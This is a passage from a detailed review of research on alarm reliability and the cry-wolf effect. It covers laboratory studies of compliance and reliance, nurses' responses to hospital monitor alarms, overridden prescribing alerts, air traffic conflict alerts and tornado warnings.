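The image of the container was always right, but an X-ray of a suitcase or a suspicious line in a computer log can leave the person who checks it unsure. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes an experiment in which 60 students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and looked for the digit 3, a task similar to screening luggage. In some blocks of trials, a red or green light first indicated whether the grid contained a 3, and the lights were right between 75% and 95% of the time.

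The students gave too much weight to what they thought they saw in the grid, and their decisions were worse than if they had followed the lights alone. With the better lights, using both the grid and the lights, they reached 2.39 in the last block on d′, a measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets. Following the lights alone would have given 3.03. With the worse lights they scored 1.46, when following the lights would have given 1.93.

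A cross-check therefore protects against the cry-wolf effect only if it improves on the alarm. A poor cross-check gives people a reason to overrule true alarms, and they may do so more confidently than people who didn't check.

### Compliance and reliance

The discussion so far has mostly been about how people respond when an alarm sounds. False alarms could also change what people do while the alarm is silent, which matters because it is silent for most of the working day.

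Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment from 2001 in which students classified items in a simulated factory with the help of a warning light. He later argued that the two should depend on different things. For someone who cannot check, the decision to act on an alarm rests on the PPV and the costs of the two mistakes. By the same reasoning, a rational person stays passive during silence when

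(1 − NPV) × m < NPV × f

where NPV is the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are safe. The PPV does not appear in this rule, and the NPV does not appear in the rule for alarms. If people follow these rules, false alarms should damage only compliance, while misses should damage only reliance.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures with an unreliable aid. They handled the failures worse when the aid gave more false alarms. When it missed more failures, their other tasks suffered, presumably because they kept checking the gauges instead of relying on the aid. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

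Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reached a different conclusion in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report published as a journal article in 2007. They note that false alarms had seemed to affect both compliance and reliance in the drone experiments, but that the measures were too weak to settle the question. Participants in those experiments had typically encountered only two or three errors of one kind.

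In their own experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that required mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid for detecting these failures, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The researchers told each group what kind of error to expect.

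False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. They still answered 93% of true alarms, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay while they checked the gauge. Misses did not slow responses in this way. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

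Before any alarm had sounded, the average tracking error was 243 in the group with false alarms, compared with 182 in the group with misses and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. This was surprising because the aid that gave false alarms never missed, so students had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. On trials in which the aid stayed silent throughout, students with false alarms also tracked worse than those with the perfect aid, by about 1.9 standard deviations. With only about eight students per group, these estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the false-alarm group and the miss group could be due to chance. But the comparison with the perfect aid is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of compliance from reliance.

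### Why false alarms might damage reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest that alarms interrupt the other task, or that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so make people distrust the aid as a whole. They also consider that people may look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm.

Interruption seems unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers measured tracking at the start of each 30-second trial, at least 18 seconds after any alarm in the previous trial.

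Preparation is more plausible than they allow. They doubt it because the students responded slowly to the alarm, but someone who has looked at a difficult gauge beforehand may still need to look again. The students also had good reason to prepare, because their aid sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials. If an alarm is almost certain and will require arithmetic, starting early is sensible even if you fully trust the aid when it is silent. Worse tracking would then result from frequent alarms rather than reduced reliance on the aid.

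In the chemical plant task, by comparison, students could not inspect a container before its light came on. Even at a PPV of 0.1, the students left almost all green lights unchecked. Manzey and colleagues found no sign in any of their four experiments that false alarms damaged reliance. They had not designed the experiments to test for this, though, and the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights.

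*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports an eye-tracking experiment that compared groups with no aid, a perfect aid, and aids that were 60% reliable because of either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. People would look at the gauges whether they distrusted the alarm's silence or were preparing for the next alarm, so the result fits either explanation.

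The results of the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues are harder to explain by preparation, because the light came on before the students saw the grid. The researchers held the NPV at 0.9 and compared PPVs of 0.75 and 0.95, then held the PPV at 0.9 and compared the same two values of the NPV. They measured reliance by comparing how readily students reported a 3 after a green light and without any light.

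Changing the NPV had no effect on compliance. But the PPV explained about 26% of the variation in reliance, and students whose red lights had a PPV of 0.75 did not rely on the green ones at all. False alarms were no more noticeable than misses in this experiment, since a light appeared in every trial and the students learned afterwards whether it had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so that any sign of a faulty system makes them reluctant to do nothing. That would fit the behaviour of the students in the chemical plant experiment, who checked green lights when only 7% were wrong.

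Stephen Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) also found that false alarms affect both compliance and reliance, according to Manzey and colleagues. Misses, however, did not damage compliance in the gauge or digit-search experiments, which they would have done if people had a single level of trust that rose and fell with every error. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four models of trust in a task where an aid gave advice before each image, and only the model with more than one process fitted the results.

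Compliance may also depend on how often people think an alarm is correct, rather than on how much they trust it. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, asked 56 students how much they trusted alarms they could not check. The students' estimates of the PPV predicted how many alarms they answered, and their trust ratings did not improve the prediction. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at 0.1, perhaps because an alarm that is nearly always false is predictable.

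The evidence suggests that false alarms can reduce reliance, but it comes from small experiments, and the effect does not appear in all of them. The effect of false alarms on compliance is much better established.

### A sensitive alert that helped pilots

Wickens and Colcombe found with student pilots that designers should not accept more misses to avoid false alarms, even if false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. Twelve pilots had an alert that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and 12 others had one with a lower threshold, which made four false alarms for every miss.

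The pilots with the more sensitive alert were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89), and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They showed a mild cry-wolf effect, taking about a second longer to respond when the joystick task was easy, but their average response time was not significantly different.

Wickens and Colcombe expected a lower threshold to affect the joystick task in two opposing ways. Pilots who can rely on the alert's silence don't need to keep looking at the traffic display, but they have to deal with more alarms. In this case the first effect was stronger. Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain the large improvement in detection. Slower responses may have given the pilots more time to see where an aircraft was heading. The sensitive alert was also slightly more accurate, and differences between the groups may have contributed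 because the comparison is between two experiments with different pilots.

The alerts in this study were much better than the ones in the gauge experiment:

| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge task, many false alarms | 100% | 80% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gauge task, many misses | 20% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Traffic task, four false alarms per miss | 91% | 47% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
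| Traffic task, equal errors | 78% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In the traffic task, lowering the threshold raised the NPV by 11 points and reduced the PPV by only six, so silence became considerably more trustworthy and most alarms were still true. The gauge aid with many false alarms sounded in 80% of safe trials, so its alarms gave the students very little information.

The overall accuracy of the aids may matter too. The gauge aids were right in 60% of trials and the traffic alerts in about 75%. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's analysis of 22 studies, in which people did worse with an aid than without one if its reliability was below about 70%. In their own experiment, Onnasch and colleagues gave 65 students either no alarm or one that missed between 6% and 31% of failures. Every alarm improved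 monitoring, but students with the least reliable one had to pay more attention to the gauges and did worse on another task.

A 70% cutoff is not much use when dangers are rare, though. The detector in the first example was right in 95% of cases, but 98% of its alarms were false.

The result from the traffic display is also hard to apply to rare dangers, because about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending it to systems whose PPV is well below 0.5. When only one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct at any sensible threshold. Lowering the first detector's threshold so that its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5% increases its NPV from 99.995% to 99.999%, which nobody would notice, while its PPV falls from 9% to 2%. Pilots benefited from a more sensitive alert partly because it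 let them stop watching the traffic, but someone who already relies on the alert's silence would only get more alarms.

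## Observation of hospital alarms

Nurses may respond to alarms quite differently from students in a simulated chemical plant. Researchers have counted hospital alarms, filmed nurses' responses and searched the records of prescribing software. Most of the alarms need no action, and staff leave many of them unanswered. It is harder to establish that staff leave alarms unanswered because most need no action.

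### How many alarms there are

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, about 85% of which only put a message on the screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

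Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer's default alert for a slow heartbeat or atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) was a silent message, but the hospital had changed both to a beep. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation were one source of the excess alarms.

Newer counts are just as high. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments, with about one every 30 seconds at each of the two larger ones. About 85% were technical alarms, which mean the monitor can't get a reading, often because a sensor has come loose. Klopfenstein and colleagues counted about 13.5 million alarms from 7,163 intensive care patients in Berlin, nearly 1,900 per patient, although the records were complete for only one unit.

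*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms in 16,212 hours of monitoring 49 premature infants in a Kenyan newborn unit, or about 35 an hour. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Masabo and colleagues infer that many of the short alarms needed no action, which is plausible, but they did not check the infants' condition at the time.

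### Why the share of false alarms varies so much

Published figures for the share of false alarms vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 15.3% of intensive care alarms were false, another in which 43.6% were, and an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms need no intervention. Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of the alarms they examined were false.

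Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up false alarms with nonactionable ones. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, judged 2,445 alarms at a children's hospital on both validity and actionability. They called an alarm valid if the monitor had correctly identified the child's physical state. They called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

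| Setting | Alarms judged | False (not valid) | Nonactionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,014 | 24% | 87% |
| General ward | 1,431 | 61% | 99% |

The heart rate alarms on the ward are the most extreme case. Of the 266 alarms, 87% were correct, but none needed any action. Masabo and colleagues describe a similar problem with oxygen. In their unit, 44.5% of all readings were above the upper alarm limit. That limit matters mainly for infants receiving extra oxygen, and the study protocol advised staff to switch it off for the others, but they did not always do so.

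The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the type of alarm. Drew and colleagues' rate of 88.8% covers 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, about half a percent of the alarms they recorded. Four nurse scientists judged these alarms by comparing the heart signal with other evidence. An alarm for a stopped heart was false if, for example, any of the seven available views of the heart's electrical activity showed a beat, or if the patient's blood pressure hadn't dropped.

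Rhythm alarms are especially prone to error because the monitor has to analyze the shape of a signal, which a patient can distort by brushing their teeth. A heart rate alarm only requires comparing a number with a limit. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 95% of heart rate alarms were valid, compared with 3% of alarms for less serious rhythm disturbances. The 88.8% false alarm rate therefore does not apply to all intensive care alarms. Even true rhythm alarms were seldom useful. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

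Researchers must also choose which alarms to leave out. The review *From perception to response* describes a wearable monitor that produced 972 alerts, of which 878 were technical. The other 94 were about the patient's body, and reviewers judged 33 of them true and 41 false, and could not decide about 20. True alerts were therefore 3% of all alerts, 35% of those about the patient's body, or 45% of the 74 that reviewers could classify. Researchers also have to decide how to count alarms that staff set off themselves, for instance by moving a patient. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, Lawless classified 68% of 2,176 alarms in an intensive care unit as false, 26% as caused by staff and 5% as significant. Counting the staff-induced alarms as false raises the false share from 68% to 94%.

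The base rate of actionable alarms also varies between wards. Bonafide and colleagues found that 12.9% of alarms were actionable in the intensive care unit, compared with 1.0% on the general ward. This is roughly what one would expect if the two wards use similar monitors and the general ward's children are healthier.

### Slower responses after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses down. Between August 2012 and July 2013, they filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room. Half the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Most alarms also sent the nurse a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", but not the reason for the alarm.

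The researchers timed only alarms that might signal a dangerous condition and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They stopped timing when the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. For each alarm, they also counted the child's nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Nonactionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 90% (minutes) | Modeled response (minutes, 95% confidence interval) |
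|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

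The last column comes from a statistical model fitted to the response times. By this measure, intensive care nurses took three times as long to respond in the highest group as in the lowest, and ward nurses took twice as long. In both settings, the lowest group differed significantly from each of the two higher groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This looks like alarm fatigue, and the intensive care figures fit it well. On the ward, though, the median response time did not rise with the number of earlier alarms, and it was shortest in the group with the most. Only the slowest responses were longer in that group. A quarter of its alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or more, compared with about 18 minutes or more in the group with the fewest earlier alarms.

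If nurses had gradually become less responsive, most of their responses would probably have slowed down. A few very slow responses look more like times when a nurse stayed away from one room for a long time. Each alarm during such an absence counts as a separate slow response, so the 58 alarms in the highest group may represent only a handful of absences.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone fixes it, so a long absence can produce a high alarm count.

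Children with many alarms also differ from other children. Some are restless and pull at their wires, and some have a chronic illness that keeps their readings near the limit. A nurse who knows this has good reason to take longer to respond. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload, age or severity of illness, and they describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue rather than proof of it. The same objection applies to an earlier study they cite, which similarly found that nurses were slowest to answer oxygen alarms for the quarter of adult orthopedic patients who had the most alarms.

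### A larger study without the effect

Bonafide's group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit of the same hospital for 551 hours, which gave them enough data to adjust for other influences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 (about one in 235) were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and it did not vary with the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

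Several other things did:

| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Child is on another service | 11.1 |
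| An earlier alarm for the child needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Responses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift, according to the hospital's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

Most of these differences make sense if nurses are estimating how likely it is that a child is in danger and nobody else will notice. Parents can call for help, and a child who has needed treatment before is more likely to need it again. Bonafide and colleagues also explain the results this way, saying that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is life-threatening.

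The result is evidence against the idea that a nurse stops noticing a child's alarms after two noisy hours. It is much weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect. In the laboratory, people responded to the share of alarms that were true rather than to the number of alarms. On this unit, under half a percent of alarms were actionable, and a child with 100 useless alarms in two hours has the same actionable share, zero, as a child with ten. Nurses who had learned long ago that the alarms were nearly always useless would have no reason to become more skeptical over two hours. Nurses responded faster after a child had had an alarm that needed intervention, which is consistent with their learning about each child's alarms separately, although those children were probably sicker too.

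HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) gives a different interpretation in its headline. The best support for it is that nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as beginners. Years of useless alarms might have slowed them down. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognizing which alarms can wait, and beginners may hurry because they can't tell. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how quickly the two groups answered alarms that mattered, and 50 such alarms are too few.

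The hospital reported that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and took this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. This is the most reassuring finding in the research on hospital alarms, but there are two reasons for caution.

The definition of "actionable" may favor quick responses. If a child's oxygen level drops for two minutes and recovers by itself, a nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, the child has already recovered and the same alarm may not seem actionable. In the 2015 study, reviewers could count an unanswered alarm as actionable if they thought someone should have intervened. This reduces the problem but depends on the reviewers' judgment.

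An average can also hide some very late responses. If the average is a mean, fewer than five of the 50 alarms could have gone unanswered for ten minutes or more, but if it is a median, nearly half could have.

Nurses answered lethal rhythm alarms much faster than any others, even though rhythm alarms are among the least reliable. The 2015 study's table of alarms includes only five for critical rhythms, and all five were false. If nurses had simply matched their responses to the PPV, they would have neglected this type of alarm. They seem to have also weighed the harm of missing a true one, which is necessary to minimize expected harm. The students in the laboratory had little reason to do this.

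### Which alarms nurses choose to answer

Nurses on this unit could not have answered every alarm. Each child's monitor gave about 21 an hour, so a nurse with three such children would get roughly one a minute. Some sounded while somebody was already in the room, but if each visit took two minutes, the 235 visits needed to find one actionable alarm would still take nearly eight hours. Judging whether nurses have alarm fatigue therefore requires knowing which alarms they leave unanswered, not just that they leave most of them.

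*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses and asked about their responses to alarms. For 67% of alarms heard outside the patient's room, the nurse chose not to respond and did not investigate further. The most common reason was something reassuring about the situation, such as a medical team already at the bedside. In 14 of the 207 responses observed, the nurse judged that the child needed an intervention.

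*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) studies the most urgent alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each infant has a private room. The researchers put a camera on the monitors of ten infants for a total of 2,369 hours and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

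The odds that a nurse would respond were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator problem than for low oxygen. The odds also rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, while nurses who responded typically took 55 seconds to arrive, so most of these alarms would have stopped before anyone could get there. Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is a kind of cross-check, and its only drawback is the delay. That delay may matter for premature infants, since Joshi and colleagues cite research linking episodes of low oxygen longer than a minute to death and disability in the most premature ones.

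The nurses' survey answers were consistent with the recordings. Most of the 56 nurses surveyed called critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they responded by going straight to the room. They said they looked at their handheld device first and considered what they knew about the infant. They did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle.

The differences between infants are hard to explain by the number of alarms alone. From the figures for each infant, one can work out roughly how often a nurse came within 90 seconds when none was present:

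| Infant | Critical alarms recorded | Share answered within 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms (chronic lung disease) | 1,573 | 17% |
| Second most alarms | 1,284 | 28% |
| Blood infection | 517 | 48% |
| Fewest alarms | 75 | 10% |

Nurses most neglected the infant with the fewest alarms and went most often to one with a serious infection. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that nurses responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. Ten infants are too few to rule out an effect of alarm numbers, but the infant's condition seems to have mattered more in this unit.

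Staff in the Swedish emergency departments also put the serious alarms first. Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor, and the median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for milder ones. An extra 48 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about ten seconds for milder alarms and less than half a second for severe ones. However, staff could confirm an alarm by pressing a button, without examining the patient, and the hours with more alarms were probably also the hours with more patients.

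Some of the staff Johansson and colleagues interviewed described the cry-wolf effect. One nurse said that after many alarms that turned out to be nothing, "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off." Others thought their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms. These accounts are compatible, since a nurse can distrust most alarms and still respond quickly to a few.

This way of choosing is only as reliable as the information behind it. A nurse who relies on a child's diagnosis and recent history will be good at predicting emergencies that fit that information but bad at predicting others, such as a sudden collapse in a child who has been stable all week. Such events are so rare that 551 hours of video might not contain one. Investigators have attributed deaths to ignored alarms, and these deaths could occur even if nurses judge correctly almost every time.

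### Overridden warnings in prescribing software

Doctors reject drug warnings even more consistently than nurses ignore monitors. Ancker and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of software alerts. In their own records from New York, the 112 clinicians received 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies and accepted fewer than 1%. Physicians accepted about 0.2% and nurse practitioners about 0.9%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more because they have less training in pharmacology. They also mention probability matching as a possible explanation for low acceptance in general, but at rates this low it can't be distinguished from ignoring every warning.

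Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who overrode the first drug warning for a patient overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient within the year, compared with 58% when they had accepted the first. For reminders about vaccines and tests, the rates were 88% and 52%. Habit could explain the difference, but many overrides are correct, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble. The researchers did not review whether the overrides were appropriate.

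Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as the number of reminders and repeats increased, which suggests overload. But in the same records, they became nearly twice as likely to accept a reminder with each additional drug warning per visit, whereas overload should have made them less likely to accept one. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference, such as having patients on many medicines, explains this result. Unmeasured differences could equally explain the results that support overload.

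Part of the association may also come from low acceptance causing repeated reminders, a problem similar to that of the loose sensor. When a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue test, the test is still overdue at the next visit, so the reminder is likely to come back. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more reminders and more repeats for that reason alone.

Timing is a simpler explanation for some of the overrides. The reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues tended to dismiss alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else. Clinicians can dismiss a badly timed alert the first time they see it, before any fatigue has developed.

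Finding out whether alerts make clinicians careless requires judging which overrides were mistakes. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which experts did this for drug-interaction warnings. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from excessive alerts than any overall override rate, because a doctor exercising good judgment would not make more mistakes when unimportant warnings surrounded the important one.

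## Records of air traffic alerts and public warnings

Radar records show whether two aircraft were about to pass too close to each other and whether either one turned, climbed or descended in time. Researchers can therefore count missed responses to true alerts separately from cases where people sensibly ignored false ones. This is harder with hospital records, which seldom show whether a patient was in danger when staff did not respond to an alarm.

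### Conflict alerts at five control facilities

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect at five facilities that handle aircraft between airports, and reported their work in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) and a journal article the same year. The journal article covers 495 alerts, 45% of them false. For each alert, the researchers used radar tracks to determine whether the danger was real, whether an aircraft changed course, and how long the change took.

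Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that controllers answered late or not at all. Such a pattern would be expected if false alerts had taught controllers to distrust the system. These facilities did not have more losses of separation either. Controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared.

The laboratory experiments would not have predicted much of a cry-wolf effect at these facilities. If 45% of alerts are false, the PPV is 0.55. At that level, people in the tracking experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly even though, unlike controllers, they could not check the warnings.

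### Whether controllers need the alert

The obvious explanation for the result is that controllers can see the traffic for themselves. The course changes they made before an alert support this. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) likewise write in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that controllers work alongside the software to keep aircraft apart rather than waiting passively for alerts.

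If this explanation is right, though, the study is weak evidence about alerts that people depend on. An alert matters most when the controller has overlooked a conflict, and such cases may be rare. About 272 of the 495 alerts were true. If controllers had already noticed 95% of those conflicts, only about 14 alerts, or fewer than three per facility, would have involved a conflict they had missed. Even a large cry-wolf effect could go undetected in so few cases.

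Early action also makes it harder to classify the alerts. Suppose a controller notices a conflict and instructs one aircraft to turn, but the alert appears before the software has registered the turn. The aircraft pass at a safe distance, and the alert may look false afterwards. Facilities with vigilant controllers could therefore have more false alerts and fewer late responses, which would hide a cry-wolf effect if there was one. The sample is also small. If each of the five facilities counts as one data point, the correlation between false alerts and missed responses would have to be about 0.88 to reach statistical significance.

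Many false or unneeded alerts are also easy for controllers to recognize. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. The aircraft briefly point straight at each other, so the software predicts a collision, but the controller knows that both will keep turning. A fast descent can trigger a minimum safe altitude warning, which signals that an aircraft is too close to the ground, even though the pilot is about to level off. Controllers cannot mark a problem as seen and dealt with, so the system keeps warning them. They can dismiss these warnings without losing trust in other alerts, as an experienced nurse might dismiss some alarms for a familiar patient.

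Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated how many alerts needed no intervention from the controller. Ruskin and colleagues give their figures:

| Alert | Between airports | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Minimum safe altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

In both settings, the altitude warning was unnecessary more often than the conflict alert. Yet Ruskin and colleagues cite another study by the same group in which controllers tended to respond faster to altitude warnings because they considered them more urgent. Like the nurses who hurried to lethal rhythm alarms, the controllers seem to consider how bad it would be to ignore a true warning.

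This protection disappears if staff switch the alert off, as they did with the altitude warnings at Guam before a fatal crash there.

### An alert that was almost never true

A system in West Africa had a far lower PPV. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts the system recorded between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false, although the paper gives the percentage as 99.99%.

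Most of these alerts came from the system's failure to combine two sources of position data. In 229 cases, it displayed one aircraft twice and warned of a collision between the two. In another 29 cases, both displayed positions were false. Only 57 alerts involved two real aircraft, and 55 of those pairs were far enough apart. Some of the 55 arose because controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace. The controllers knew that this set off the alert.

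Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they normally analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven (27%) said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said these alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

The whole airspace had just under one alert a day, compared with 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the San Francisco intensive care units. Controllers who hear an alert so rarely are unlikely to have become habituated to the sound, so distrust is a much better explanation for any failure to respond. Most of the controllers surveyed said they kept checking, even though the alerts had a PPV of only 0.6%, but they may not want to admit to ignoring a safety alert.

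No incidents occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues attribute this partly to controllers anticipating conflicts with the help of other, more accurate alerts. But only two alerts were true, so there was very little opportunity for an incident. If each had gone to a randomly chosen controller from the survey, there would have been a 53% chance that neither alert reached a controller who inhibits alerts.

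False alerts could also make controllers trust accurate ones less. Ruskin and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people used up to eight automated aids. When one aid made errors, people quickly began to lose trust in the others, even though those made no mistakes. Controllers who know exactly why an alert is wrong may be less prone to this, but nobody seems to have tested that at work.

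### Tornado warnings and casualties

Members of the public have less information than controllers for judging a warning, and many will never experience the danger it describes. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this standard, about three quarters of its warnings are false, a PPV of about 0.25. Weather researchers call the share of warnings that are false the "false alarm ratio", which equals 1 minus the PPV and is different from the false alarm rate.

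Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period over which they measured the share. They adjusted for other influences, including tornado strength and warning lead time.

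These effects are large and the outcome is important, but the study did not observe how people responded to warnings. False warnings may have made people less willing to shelter, or something else about an area may cause both false warnings and deaths. For example, forecasters might issue more false warnings where tornadoes are hard to detect, and residents might also find those tornadoes harder to see coming. A regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured.

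Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by changing its threshold for issuing warnings, either to detect more tornadoes with more false alarms or to reduce false alarms and miss more tornadoes.

Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Kevin Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit despite these risks. If the 2009 estimate still holds, though, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

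### Whether residents notice false warnings

A cry-wolf effect requires people to learn that warnings are often false. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) tested this by interviewing 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked people what they had done and how often they thought false alarms occurred, and they looked up the share of warnings in each county that had been false.

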